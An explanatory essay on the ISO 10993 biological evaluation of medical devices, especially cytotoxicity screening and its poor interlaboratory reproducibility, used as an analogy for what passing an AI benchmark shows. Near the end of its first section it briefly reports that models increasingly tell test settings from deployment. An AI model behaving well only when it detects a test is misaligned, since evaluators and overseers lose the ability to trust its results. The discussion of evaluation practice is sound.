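# Screening Tests as Necessary but Not Sufficient: What the ISO 10993 Pathway for Medical Devices Suggests for AI Benchmarks

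## Safety screening for medical devices and AI systems: the basic ideas

A screening test, or screen, is an inexpensive early test used to decide what happens next to a product. It does not settle whether the product is safe. Makers of medical devices commonly start with a screen in which a laboratory exposes living cells in a dish to the device, or to a liquid in which the device has soaked, and checks the cells for damage. The rough counterpart for AI systems is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule. Even if a quick test is worth running on every product, people still need to know what they can conclude from a pass.

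A pass means that the testers did not find the harm they were looking for. For a medical device, passing the cell test permits the next step, which may involve animals and later patients. A pass differs from certification, which is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements. This difference is easier to miss in AI, because a benchmark score often reaches the public as a single number with no later stage of testing to follow.

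### Why device makers test cells first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a very wide range of products as medical devices, with examples in its *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* running from tongue depressors and bedpans to programmable pacemakers. Under the statute, a device serves to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Unlike most drugs, it does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in the body.

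A medical device can cause chemical harm even if it does not work chemically. A plastic part may carry leftover solvent from the factory, and a badly finished nickel-titanium stent can release nickel into the surrounding tissue. Rough surfaces and loose particles can also cause harm. *ISO 10993-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), gives simpler examples: a pacemaker that causes an allergic reaction and a wound dressing that irritates the skin.

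Biocompatibility is a device's ability to do its job in contact with the body without unacceptable biological harm. The definition in FDA's *Glossary of Biocompatibility Terms* requires "an appropriate host response in a specific situation", so biocompatibility depends on how a material is used. The electronics inside a pacemaker, for example, commonly contain chemicals that could poison tissue, but the device is acceptable if its sealed case keeps them in. Nobody can therefore call a material safe for every medical use. According to FDA's *Basics of Biocompatibility*, the agency judges the whole finished device and does not approve individual materials.

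ISO 10993 is the international series of standards for judging the biological safety of medical devices. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes it. Part 1 sets out the evaluation process, and its sixth edition is ISO's *Biological evaluation of medical devices* (2025). Part 5 covers tests in laboratory dishes for cytotoxicity (damage to or death of cells). Other parts cover topics such as skin sensitisation, effects on blood and sample preparation.

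Part 1 matches the tests to the device rather than prescribing one battery (a set of tests run together as one screen) for every device. The manufacturer first considers what the device is made of, which tissues it touches and for how long (up to 24 hours, up to 30 days, or longer). It then reviews what is already known about the materials and about similar devices, and runs tests to fill the remaining gaps.

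Manufacturers test materials on cells before animals and people partly to save money. A cell test costs less than an animal study, and a manufacturer that finds a toxic ingredient early can still change the formulation. Testing cells first also serves ISO's ethical aim of reducing, refining and, where possible, replacing animal tests. FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Use of International Standard ISO 10993-1* (2023), supports preferring laboratory methods to animal tests when they yield equally relevant information.

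A less obvious reason to test on cells and animals first is that clinical studies, in FDA's view, are generally not sensitive enough to reveal biocompatibility problems. If a blood vessel becomes blocked at the site of a stent, for example, the cause might be a toxic material or damage done while the surgeon was inserting the stent. But ISO warns that the response of cells or animals can differ from the response in clinical use, and that some people react badly even to well-established materials.

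The laboratory also has to choose the test article, the exact item it will test, which may differ from the device the company sells. FDA recommends testing the device in its final finished form. Where that is impossible, it accepts a representative sample that has gone through the same manufacturing and sterilisation. A company that changes its resin supplier after the test may be selling a device made from untested material.

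### What the AI tests are

The same problem occurs in AI, where people often use "model" loosely to mean a whole product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. A score obtained on the model alone applies only to the model, because the product built on it may have content filters that make it safer or access to tools that makes it more dangerous.

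A meal-planning chatbot that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) included in a pilot evaluation illustrates how the main kinds of test differ. In the part most like a benchmark, NIST wrote the prompts in advance, such as a question about how to make Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs given the user's nut allergies. A second group of testers had instructions to make the application break its rules, for example by producing a recipe with a prohibited ingredient. NIST also asked people to plan a meal around their own dietary needs and chat for as long as they liked.

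The rule-breaking exercise is a red-team trial, a structured attempt by people or programs to make an AI system fail or do harm. Its advantage over a benchmark's fixed list of prompts is that the attackers can adapt. If a blunt request for peanuts fails, a tester can try asking for a sauce that contains them.

NIST's third exercise used realistic conversations, but the participants knew they were taking part in a test. Limited deployment goes further by putting the system into real use, with restricted users, tasks or permissions, and with monitoring and a way to stop it. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes introducing AI-assisted reports on medical scans in stages. The software first runs in "shadow mode", processing scans in the real technical environment while radiologists see none of its output. Selected users then review its suggestions, and wider use follows only if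 performance is acceptable and the hospital can roll the software back. Software engineers similarly use canary releases, which expose a new version to users gradually. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) pairs canary releases with automatic triggers for withdrawal, such as an alert that the system is leaking data.

Each step in such a testing sequence is a stage, and a gate is the rule that decides whether the next stage may begin. Public bodies already describe automated tests in terms that suit an early stage. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends them as a "baseline or screening tool" alongside periodic human review. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly for organisations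 short of time, expertise or resources, but states that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### Two kinds of benchmark

Most well-known AI benchmarks measure how well a system performs tasks such as answering science questions or repairing software, so higher scores are better. Others test for problems, and a good result is to find none.

Trouble can mean a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a computer network, or harmful behaviour, such as helping a user break into one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. A system that has shown it can do something may still seldom or never try to do it in use. Good behaviour also does not show that the ability is missing. A model that refuses to write an attack program passes a test of behaviour, but the tester still does not know whether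 it could have written one.

The distinction also changes who bears the consequences of a careless test. Badly worded questions lower a model's score on a performance benchmark, which gives the developer reason to complain, but they help the model pass a test for a dangerous capability. Tests for dangerous capabilities therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to bring out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record which prompts and settings they tried, and whether the model's safeguards were on or off. Without that record, a reader cannot tell whether the model passed because it lacks the capability or because the tester did too little to elicit it.

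Some benchmarks belong to both kinds, depending on who uses the results. A high score on hacking tasks is a good sign for a company that wants a model to find vulnerabilities in its own software, but a warning for anyone deciding whether to release that model to the public.

The cell test checks for harm, so it corresponds to AI benchmarks that also check for harm. A performance benchmark is more like a bench test of whether an infusion pump delivers the right dose. That test is essential, but it is not evidence that the pump's tubing is non-toxic. Likewise, a top score in mathematics is not evidence that a chatbot will behave safely.

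### False passes and false alarms

Cooks have long screened eggs by putting them in a bowl of water and throwing away any that float. An egg loses moisture through its shell as it ages, and the air pocket inside it grows, so old eggs tend to float.

Suppose a cook tests 100 eggs by putting them in water, and 10 of them would make somebody ill (the numbers are invented). Eight of the harmful eggs are old and float. The other two are fresh but carry salmonella, and they sink. Of the 90 harmless eggs, 81 sink, and the other 9 float because they are old.

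The two contaminated eggs that sank are false passes, meaning harmful items that the cook passed. Statisticians call these false negatives. The nine edible eggs in the bin are false alarms, or false positives. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the test catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it passes, here 81 out of 90, or 90%.

The cook tested the two contaminated eggs correctly. Floating is a sign of age, and those eggs were fresh, so they would pass again even if the cook repeated the test more carefully. A false pass can come from sloppy work or from a well-run test for a different harm. The test's sensitivity therefore depends on what counts as harmful. If only old, rotten eggs count, the test caught eight out of eight.

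### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

People often call an early test necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" has at least three meanings here, and the device rules treat them differently.

It may mean that the manufacturer must consider the test. FDA lists cytotoxicity among the biological effects that a manufacturer should generally consider for a device that touches the body. The manufacturer may then decide not to test and give its reason in writing.

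FDA does not treat screening tests as necessary in the stricter sense that somebody must actually run them. It describes its table of biological effects as a framework, not a checklist. A manufacturer using a familiar surgical steel may be able to skip some or all new tests by pointing to a marketed device with comparable tissue contact and explaining why its own manufacturing introduces no new risk.

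In the strictest sense, a necessary test is one the product must pass. The device rules are looser than that, because a manufacturer has to explain a bad result in a cell test, but the explanation is sometimes enough. For example, skin electrodes whose adhesive contains detergent can be expected to damage cells, but FDA may still accept them if the manufacturer confirms that nothing else in the electrode is responsible. Dental etchants are acids, and the manufacturer of a new one may need to show that it is no more toxic to cells than a comparable product already on the market.

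So the cell test is strictly necessary only in that manufacturers have to deal with the question it addresses. AI developers have handled some bad or unclear results similarly. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies did not require a clean result before release. It is harder to check whether the added safeguards were as good an answer as the detergent in the adhesive.

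A test is sufficient if passing it is enough to establish that the product is safe. Such a test would have no false passes for any harm that matters in use. The float test is not sufficient because it gave two eggs false passes. Some AI engineers also distinguish necessary tests from sufficient ones. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a scheme for updating AI components in robots and other systems. A new version must be compatible with the rest of the system before deployment, but it can pass that check and still fail in a sandbox, an isolated environment for trying it out.

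### The comparison is an analogy

ISO 10993 does not apply to AI software itself. FDA gives stand-alone software as its example of a device that has no contact with the body and so needs no biocompatibility testing. Using the standard to discuss AI benchmarks is an argument by analogy, which assumes that a lesson from one practice may hold for another because the two are alike in some respects. The argument is only as strong as the similarity on the points the lesson depends on, and each of those points needs to be tested separately.

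Medical device screening and AI benchmarking seem alike in one important way. In both fields, people run a cheap test on a sample under artificial conditions, but the harm they worry about would occur later, under other conditions. That gap is the main reason not to read too much into a pass, and it applies even if AI models do not resemble living tissue.

The comparison looks weaker on other points. A manufacturer can usually say which tissue a catheter will touch and for how many hours, and can choose tests to match. The developer of a general-purpose AI system has no such list of uses. A piece of plastic also cannot detect that it is in a laboratory, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment. Repeating a test would reassure a toxicologist, but if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, repeating the benchmark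 may just produce the same false pass.

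## How a cytotoxicity test works and how reliably laboratories reproduce it

Repeating a cell test is reassuring only if laboratories tend to get the same result from the same product. Part 5 of ISO 10993 describes how to run the test but leaves many details to the laboratory, and those details can determine whether a product passes.

The most common form of the test uses an extract, the liquid in which the device has soaked.

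### Making the extract

When a laboratory tests plastic tubing that will carry fluid into a patient, it uses a sterile sample if the hospital will receive the tubing sterile. Bacteria on the sample could damage the cells used in the test and make harmless tubing look toxic. Washing the sample can hide real toxicity because, as ISO notes, it can remove residues that the test should detect.

The laboratory puts the tubing in a closed container with an extraction medium, the liquid that draws chemicals out of the plastic. The quantity of liquid matters because a larger volume dilutes the chemicals more. One protocol in Part 5 recommends 6 square centimetres of surface for each millilitre, so tubing with a total surface of 50 square centimetres would need a little over 8 millilitres.

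ISO's preferred medium is the nutrient solution that cells grow in, with added serum (the liquid that remains after blood clots). This mixture keeps the cells healthy and can extract both polar substances, such as salts, and non-polar ones, such as oils. But proteins in the serum can bind to toxic chemicals and hide their effect.

Part 5 gives four standard combinations of time and temperature: 24 hours at 37 °C, 72 hours at 50 °C, 24 hours at 70 °C, or one hour at 121 °C. Medium with serum is suitable only for the first, since more heat can damage the serum. Too much heat can also change the plastic, so that the laboratory tests a material patients will not be exposed to. The aim is to simulate or exaggerate clinical use without altering the sample. ISO acknowledges that the four combinations are based on historical precedent.

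### Measuring the damage

Part 5 includes four worked protocols for measuring the effect on cells. One uses a yellow dye called MTT and takes three days.

On the first day, a technician puts about 10,000 mouse cells into each well of a plastic plate. The cells are usually L929, a long-established line of fibroblasts (cells from connective tissue). After the cells have had a day to settle and start dividing, the technician replaces the liquid in some wells with the extract and in others with a blank, which is extraction medium that has gone through the same process without any tubing in it.

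After another 24 hours, the technician removes the liquid and adds the dye. Living cells turn it into a blue-violet substance, and dead cells do not. Two hours later, the technician dissolves the coloured substance in alcohol and measures how much light it absorbs at a wavelength of 570 nanometres. This reading is the optical density (OD), and a higher reading suggests more living cells. The formula for viability is:

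Viability (%) = 100 × (average OD of the extract wells ÷ average OD of the blank wells)

Suppose the blank wells average 0.80 and the extract wells average 0.52. Viability is then 65%, a loss of 35%. ISO counts a loss of more than 30% as a cytotoxic effect, so the tubing fails. If the extract wells had averaged 0.60, viability would have been 75% and the tubing would have passed.

The protocol also compares the full-strength extract with one diluted by half. The weaker extract should do no more damage than the stronger one. If it does, something has gone wrong and the laboratory should repeat the test.

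The dye responds to chemical activity, which is a stand-in for the number of living cells. Some chemicals from a device can turn the dye violet even without cells, so a technician who fails to remove the extract properly may record a false pass. Ramakrishnan and Daly (2026), in *Revisiting ISO 10993‐5 In Vitro Cytotoxicity Standard Tests*, found a different mismatch when they tested commercial tissue grafts made from extracellular matrix, the material that surrounds cells in the body. Without serum, MTT and a related dye, XTT, gave readings of 100% to 150%, but only about 15% of the cells were multiplying, and stains for living and dead cells showed no matching increase. The grafts passed under all four protocols, so the discrepancy did not change the result.

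The other two protocols are neutral red uptake, which measures how much of a red dye living cells absorb, and colony formation, which counts how many scattered cells grow into colonies over six days. A laboratory may instead grade the cells under a microscope, from 0 for no damage to 4 for nearly complete destruction. A grade above 2 counts as cytotoxic.

The visual and numerical rules do not quite match. Grade 2 allows up to 50% inhibition of growth, so an extract that slowed growth by 40% could pass the visual test and fail the numerical one. ISO prefers measurement but considers visual grading appropriate for screening.

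### What the controls guard against

Cells can look healthy at the end of the test because the tubing is harmless or because the test does not work. To tell which, the technician uses a positive control, a material that reliably damages cells, such as polyurethane containing an organic tin compound. If the cells survive the positive control, their survival in the tubing extract is very little evidence that the tubing is harmless.

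The negative control is a material that should do no harm, such as high-density polyethylene. Damage in those wells suggests unhealthy cells or poor handling, so if the tubing also fails, the laboratory should suspect a false alarm. The blank is the baseline in the viability formula because it shows the effect of the container, the medium and the heating alone.

ISO requires at least three replicates of each sample and control. If any control gives an unexpected response, the laboratory has to repeat the entire assay.

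### Direct and indirect contact

Testing the liquid a device has soaked in can miss harm that depends on cells touching the device. In the direct contact test, the technician lays a piece of the material on the cells, covering about a tenth of the layer, and leaves it there for at least a day. Ramakrishnan and Daly cite research on calcium phosphate materials in which extracts appeared harmless but direct contact reduced the cells' activity. The direct contact test can also give false alarms, because a piece that slides can scrape cells off the dish.

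Indirect contact tests put a barrier between the material and the cells, which protects the cells from scraping. The barrier may be a filter with very fine pores or a layer of agar, a jelly that chemicals can spread through. The agar version is unsuitable for chemicals that cannot spread through the jelly or that react with it, because a toxic device could pass the test if its toxic chemicals never reached the cells.

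The choice among these methods depends on the sample and on where and how people will use the device. Extract tests are the most common, and both large interlaboratory comparisons described below concentrated on them.

### Where the 30% threshold came from

The 30% threshold is an allowance for measurement error. It does not mark a dose that patients can tolerate.

ISO published the first edition of Part 5 in 1992 with only loose instructions for running the tests. When laboratories compared their results in 2000, the results agreed poorly. ISO's committee then drew up detailed protocols and tried them out in 2006. ISO published the results in 2023 in a technical report, ISO/TR 10993-55.

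Twelve laboratories in six countries took part. They received written protocols and three reference materials: a polyethylene sheet certified as harmless to cells and two polyurethane films containing toxic zinc compounds, one film much more toxic than the other. Eleven laboratories reported results for neutral red uptake and ten for colony formation.

Since the polyethylene was harmless, cells exposed to its extract should have formed as many colonies as untreated cells. In one laboratory they formed only 77.8% as many. The committee treated this drop of about 22% as a sign of how much such tests can vary by chance, so it decided to count only a loss of more than 30% as cytotoxic.

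With that threshold, every laboratory classified all three materials correctly. The two toxic films were easy to classify, though, because even the less toxic one left at most 14% of cells viable when the laboratories used undiluted extract.

The laboratories agreed less well on how toxic the films were. They measured toxicity by the IC50, the concentration of extract that cuts cell viability by half, so a lower IC50 means a more toxic material. For the less toxic film, the IC50 in the neutral red test ranged from 32% to 93.3% of full strength. The type of test made an even bigger difference for the more toxic film, whose average IC50 was 17% in the neutral red test and 0.87% in the colony test, where the cells spent six days in the extract instead of one.

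The neutral red protocol in Part 5 accepts a test only if sodium lauryl sulfate, a detergent used as a positive control, halves viability at a concentration between 70 and 116 micrograms per millilitre. In the 2006 figures, only four of the 11 laboratories had a result in that range. In its 2023 report, ISO calls the criterion an error and promises to remove it from the next edition, because values typical of one laboratory do not apply to others.

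### Fifty-two laboratories and two kinds of tubing

The 2006 study showed that laboratories could agree when they followed the same written protocol on well-known reference materials. *Toxic or not toxic?* (Gruber and Nickel, 2023) examined conditions closer to ordinary practice. Gruber and Nickel worked for the Johner Institute, a German consultancy that advises device manufacturers, and had noticed that manufacturers often received passing certificates from component suppliers, only for the finished product to damage cells in a later test.

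Invitations went to 250 laboratories that offer the ISO 10993-5 test. Fifty-six enrolled, and 52 laboratories in 18 countries sent in results. Each received two sets of tubing without being told what they were. One was polyethylene, which should be harmless to cells. The other was polyvinyl chloride (PVC) softened with DEHP, a plasticiser that can leach out because it is not chemically bound to the plastic.

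Before sending out the samples, Gruber and Nickel had one laboratory test each material ten times on different days. The polyethylene reduced viability by 11.5% on average and the PVC by 88.9%, with a standard deviation of only 5.5 percentage points for the PVC. The tubing was therefore fairly uniform, and a single laboratory could get similar results each time.

For the main study, they fixed the extraction at 6 square centimetres per millilitre and 37 °C for 24 hours. They told the laboratories to choose the most sensitive set-up the standard allowed and left the remaining choices to them.

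Of the 52 laboratories, 48 passed the polyethylene and 32 flagged the PVC as cytotoxic. Only 30, or 58%, got both right. Eighteen laboratories passed both materials. Two flagged the polyethylene and passed the PVC, and Gruber and Nickel suspect that they mixed up the samples. The measured loss of viability for the PVC ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 43% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

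The amount of serum seems to have made a large difference. Of the 25 laboratories that used 10% serum in the extraction medium, four missed the PVC, while all five that reported using less or none missed it. Gruber and Nickel suggest that the plasticiser does not dissolve in water, and that fatty components of the serum help draw it out of the plastic.

This conflicts with the guidance in Part 5, where two protocols cut the serum to 5% on the grounds that serum proteins can mask toxicity. Both effects may be real, so more serum could help the test detect one toxic substance but make it miss another. Gruber and Nickel cite experiments by Jablonská and colleagues (2021) in which zinc chloride was significantly less toxic to cells with 10% serum than with 5%, probably because the serum bound the zinc.

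Incubation time also affected the results. Only 16 of the 36 laboratories that left the cells in the extract for 24 hours, the minimum under the standard, flagged the PVC, compared with all six that left them in for at least 70 hours. Gruber and Nickel traced an apparent effect of the choice of dye to serum and incubation time.

These comparisons are weaker than a controlled experiment. The laboratories chose their own methods, so those that used more serum may have differed in other ways. Sixteen laboratories did not report how much serum they used. Groups of five and six laboratories are also small. In a better test, one laboratory would change the serum and the time separately while keeping everything else the same.

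Accreditation made no visible difference. Of the 52 laboratories, 47 had accreditation or a certificate of good laboratory practice. The five with neither did about as well on the PVC, though five is too few to rule out a modest benefit. Twenty laboratories missed the PVC, and at least 15 of them had accreditation or a certificate.

Other reasons for caution are that each laboratory ran the test only once and that the participants were volunteers. Gruber and Nickel's employer also advises manufacturers on choosing test conditions, which gives it an interest in showing that those conditions matter. The "right" answer for the PVC was based on what chemists know about the material and on earlier cell tests of the same kind. That answer means the tubing can damage cells in a sensitive test, but Gruber and Nickel stress that PVC devices can be safe for patients.

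Still, chance or uneven samples are unlikely to explain the result, because one laboratory's ten readings clustered around 89%, while readings from 52 laboratories covered the whole scale. The better agreement in 2006 may have come from the shared protocols, or from toxic films that were easier to detect than ordinary PVC. Both the protocols and the films changed between the two studies, so the results cannot show which mattered more.

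### Why the standard leaves so much open

It is difficult to remedy results like these by specifying every detail of the test, because Part 5 has to cover bone cement that hardens inside the patient, absorbent materials that soak up the test liquid, and metals that slowly corrode. The introduction to the standard describes a series of decisions that should lead to the most appropriate test, and ISO deliberately leaves open how the laboratory evaluates the cells. This freedom also lets laboratories adopt new methods and use harsher conditions for critical devices.

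Requiring every laboratory to follow the same protocol would be risky. For example, a rule requiring 10% serum would probably have helped more laboratories detect the PVC's toxicity, but it might also have made toxic zinc harder to detect.

The drawback is that two certificates reporting a pass under ISO 10993-5 may describe very different tests. The Johner Institute says changing the extraction ratio from 3 to 6 square centimetres per millilitre can double the measured toxicity. It has also seen combinations of test conditions reduce a bad device's result from 100% to 0%, and it warns manufacturers against using insensitive tests to mask poor results.

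After a bad result, a manufacturer may naturally ask a second laboratory for another opinion, with no intent to cheat. If that laboratory happens to use a less sensitive set-up, the manufacturer will have a pass and may sincerely believe that the first result was a mistake. Unsuitable test conditions can also have serious consequences for patients, as when a toxic eye-surgery liquid passed testing under ISO 10993-5.

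As a compromise, Gruber and Nickel propose standardising the handling of the cells as far as possible but matching the extraction to the type of material. They also propose positive controls from the same family of materials as the device. A control that releases its poison easily shows that the cells can react to that poison, but not that the medium can draw a plasticiser out of PVC. They do not recommend always choosing the conditions that produce the highest toxicity, because false alarms could keep useful devices from patients.

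Their simplest proposal resembles the advice to AI evaluators about recording prompts and settings: laboratories should report their test conditions in more detail.

ISO last revised Part 5 in 2009 and confirmed that edition in 2022. It abandoned a proposed revision on 16 June 2025, then registered a new proposal on 19 November 2025, at the first stage of its process. The published standard therefore still contains the incorrect range for the detergent control.

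According to the German standards body DIN, a 2025 European amendment only adds an annex linking the standard to the European Union's medical device regulation and leaves ISO's text unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) lists the 2009 standard, with this annex, as a harmonised standard. Devices that conform to a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so the test has gained legal weight in Europe.

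### What happens after a cytotoxic result

ISO treats a cytotoxic result mainly as a sign that the device could be toxic in the body, not as an automatic reason to reject it. A qualified person has to consider the result alongside the other biological data and the device's intended use.

A laboratory can learn more by diluting the extract until the damage stops. Both polyurethane films in the 2006 study count as cytotoxic, but in the colony test the less toxic film's extract had to be about 60 times as concentrated as the more toxic film's to have the same effect. The laboratory can also vary the serum, or analyse the extract to identify the chemical responsible. A residue from sterilisation, for example, would suggest a problem with the manufacturing process.

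Sometimes the cell damage comes from an expected part of the product, such as the detergent in the adhesive of skin electrodes. The Johner Institute gives polyurethane as another example of a material that commonly damages cells in the test. In such cases the manufacturer needs a more detailed toxicological assessment, which repeating the cell test will not provide.

The Johner Institute warns that a titanium device that consistently causes a loss of around 15% may already have a serious problem, even though it officially passes. Some residues can be dangerous to patients at concentrations that barely affect the cells. The institute therefore advises manufacturers to track the percentages from batch to batch, since growing contamination may show up there long before a batch fails.

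## From material analysis to patients: the stages of a device's evaluation

A cell test is one part of a larger evaluation, and Part 1 of ISO 10993 sets the rules for the whole. ISO describes a risk-management process in which tests fill gaps in the existing evidence. Some devices roughly follow a sequence in which a chemist analyses the material, a laboratory tests it on cells and then on animals, and doctors finally try it on patients.

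Suppose a company has spent ten years selling a titanium plate that surgeons screw to a broken bone and leave in the body. It now wants to sell a version with a polymer coating that lets tendons glide over the plate.

### Planning the evaluation and describing the device

The company begins with a written plan. According to NSAI's *New revision of important biocompatibility standard published* (2026), a summary from Ireland's standards body, the plan covers the plate's intended use, its foreseeable misuse, the biological hazards and the criteria for an acceptable risk. Fixing those criteria early makes it harder to loosen them after a bad result. But the plan contains no evidence about the plate's safety, and it can cover only the hazards its writers think of. That is one reason ISO requires competent staff with documented training and experience.

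To identify the hazards, the staff look for anything in or on the plate that could injure someone. Leftover solvent in the coating is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises when the solvent reaches the patient's tissue, and any resulting inflammation is the harm.

The company then classifies the plate by the type and duration of its contact with the body. The 2025 edition sorts devices into four groups according to whether they touch intact skin, intact mucous membranes (such as the lining of the mouth), circulating blood, or damaged surfaces and other internal tissues. The plate belongs in the last group, and its contact is long-term because it lasts more than 30 days. The surgeon's drill guide touches the patient for only a few minutes. FDA recommends testing an implant separately from accessories such as this guide, because extracting them together dilutes the chemicals from each and could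 hide a toxic one.

Contact duration is harder to determine for devices that people use repeatedly. Under the 2025 rules, any contact during a day counts as a whole contact day. A treatment probe that touches a patient for five minutes once a week for eight weeks therefore has eight contact days. This puts it in the prolonged category (more than 24 hours and up to 30 days), which needs a wider evaluation than the limited category (up to 24 hours), even though the total contact time is only 40 minutes. If a device can release a chemical known to build up in the body, the company has to treat the contact as long-term or justify doing otherwise.

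Foreseeable misuse can also change the category. If hospitals routinely leave a 24-hour wound dressing on for three days, the manufacturer can no longer rely on the label. Deciding how much misuse to consider is difficult. NAMSA's *ISO 10993-1:2025 Updates*, a guide from a company that tests devices, points out that the standard describes foreseeable misuse in two different ways. Its definition covers any misuse that could result from readily predictable behaviour, but its instructions for the evaluation refer to misuse that is systematic and that existing information suggests can happen.

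Classification shows the company which harms to consider, but not how toxic the plate is. A well-cleaned titanium plate and one covered in toxic residue would be in the same category.

### Analysing what the device contains

Chemical characterisation means finding out which substances the plate contains and which it might release. The company may get some of this information from its suppliers or from published studies. If these are not enough, a laboratory can soak the plate in solvents and analyse what comes out.

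A toxicologist can then estimate the worst case. In a hypothetical example, the coating on the largest plate holds 20 micrograms of leftover solvent, and a patient might receive two plates. If toxicologists consider 100 micrograms a day tolerable, the solvent should not poison the patient even if all 40 micrograms escape on the first day. When the total amount of a chemical is well below the level of concern, FDA asks for no further information about it.

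This reasoning can replace some biological tests, but it has limits. The choice of solvent affects what the laboratory finds, and the ISO standards for chemical characterisation set no pass mark. A new chemical added to a familiar plastic may also react with it, creating a problem that separate toxicity data on the two would not reveal.

FDA notes that chemical analysis usually cannot identify all of a finished device's risks. A list of ingredients doesn't show whether the surface is rough or polished, or how an implant's shape affects the surrounding tissue.

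### Finding the gaps

Next, the company compares the evidence it has with the evidence it needs. For a long-term implant in tissue or bone, FDA lists ten biological effects to address:

- damage to cells
- allergic sensitisation
- irritation
- fever caused by chemicals from the material
- genetic damage
- cancer
- local effects of implantation
- poisoning of the body as a whole over three different timescales, which count as three effects

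For a device that touches only intact skin, the manufacturer has to address three effects: cell damage, sensitisation and irritation. For each, the manufacturer can use existing data, run a new test or explain why neither is necessary.

The company may be able to reuse much of the evidence from the old plate for the new one. FDA typically does not accept titanium's long history of safe use in implants as sufficient evidence, because manufacturing can change the chemicals that reach the body. To avoid new testing altogether, the company would need to show that the materials, processing, storage and tissue contact match those of the earlier plate, or that the earlier plate was the worse case.

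The 2025 edition explains this argument more fully and calls it biological equivalence. A new device is biologically equivalent to an older one if it is similar enough to introduce no new or increased biological risk. NAMSA notes that manufacturers must not run animal tests where they have established equivalence. The uncoated metal might qualify, but the coating probably would not, so most of the remaining gaps concern the coating.

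Other devices have hardly any gaps. For certain products that touch only intact skin and consist of common plastics or fabrics, FDA accepts specified information about the materials in place of biocompatibility tests. It relies partly on the manufacturer's quality controls and on complaints about rashes and other reactions to reveal problems.

A gap analysis can be no more reliable than the older evidence it uses. If the earlier plate caused a slow reaction that nobody recorded, the comparison could miss the same problem in the new plate.

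### Filling the gaps with cell and animal tests

The cytotoxicity test can show whether something in the coating damages cells in a dish, but detecting permanent genetic damage requires separate tests. FDA recommends two laboratory tests, one using bacteria and the other mammalian cells, because no single test detects every kind. If either test is positive, the overall result is positive.

When a test in a dish is positive for genetic damage, FDA advises against using a more realistic animal test to rule that result out. The extract may contain too little of the chemical for the animal test to detect, so a negative result would not show that the device is safe. The manufacturer should instead look for the chemical responsible and assess the cancer risk. This departs from the ladder, because passing a later stage does not always cancel a failure at an earlier one.

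Animals are more useful for harms that involve the whole body. A dish of cells has no immune system, so a laboratory may use guinea pigs to test whether the coating causes an allergy. Like the cell test, this one needs a positive control. If a periodic check with a known allergen fails, FDA considers all the laboratory's results since the last successful check invalid.

Implantation tests examine how living tissue responds to the plate over time. Putting a sample in an animal's muscle is a useful screen, but scar tissue tends to form a capsule around the sample and can trap the chemicals that leak out, so the reaction may look worse than it would in bone. Implanting the plate on bone is more realistic, but other treatments given to the animal can make the results harder to interpret. For a new material, FDA recommends considering the muscle test even when the material is also tested at a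 realistic site.

Where possible, the company should use one animal study to answer several questions. If it already needs to study how the plate sits on a sheep's leg, for example, it can examine the nearby tissue and organs in the same animals. FDA accepts such data in place of some separate biocompatibility tests if the company designed the study to look for the relevant effects.

The coating complicates the rule that the manufacturer should test the finished device. A new plate has an intact coating, but some of it may have worn away after five years, so a test of the finished device can miss how the device later changes. FDA discusses a similar case, a metal stent with a polymer coating that may separate over time, and suggests that the manufacturer may need to evaluate the stent both with and without the coating.

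Even a full set of animal tests may not include a direct test for cancer, one of the most serious long-term harms. FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the cancer risk of long-term implants, but usually through a risk assessment based on indirect evidence from chemistry, genetic tests and published studies.

### Estimating the risk and writing the report

The company now has to combine this evidence to estimate risk, which ISO defines as the probability of a harm together with its severity. Mild irritation in one patient in 50 and a severe allergic reaction in one in 100,000 are both risks, and the company compares each with the criteria in its plan.

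If a risk is too high, the company can try to reduce it, and ISO ranks the ways of doing so. The company should first try to make the design or manufacturing process inherently safer, for example by choosing a coating that needs no toxic solvent. Protective measures, such as an extra cleaning step, come next. Warnings and training for surgeons come last. After making changes, the company must repeat the analysis, since a new cleaning agent, for example, could leave residues of its own.

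The acceptable level of risk depends on who will receive the device. In an example from FDA, a manufacturer may be able to justify using a material known to cause cancer, without further cancer testing, in a device for patients expected to live less than six months, because the benefits outweigh the risks. The same argument would fail for a bone plate in a healthy 20-year-old.

This is also the step that relies most on judgement. NAMSA observes that the standard has only a few short paragraphs on estimating risk, and that one assessor may consider a harm severe and probable while another does not. Two companies could therefore run identical tests and reach different conclusions.

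The final report records whether the company followed its plan and gives the reasons for its decisions. It covers only biological safety, not whether the plate is strong enough to hold the bone. Infection from bacteria or viruses is outside the scope of Part 1. ISO warns that the best material for biological safety can make a device work less well.

### Clinical trials and market approval

A clinical trial tests whether a device works in patients and whether its benefits justify its risks. A separate standard, ISO 14155, covers how to design and run these trials and protect participants. ISO calls a biological evaluation, the subject of ISO 10993, a prerequisite for a clinical trial.

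In practice, a clinical study can sometimes begin before the biological evaluation is complete. Suppose the company has already tried an early version of the coated plate in a few patients and then changes the plate's shape. Depending on the risk to patients, FDA may let a study of the revised design begin while the company completes some of the biological evaluation. The full evaluation can follow once the design is final. This saves time, but the first participants enter the study before all the evidence is available.

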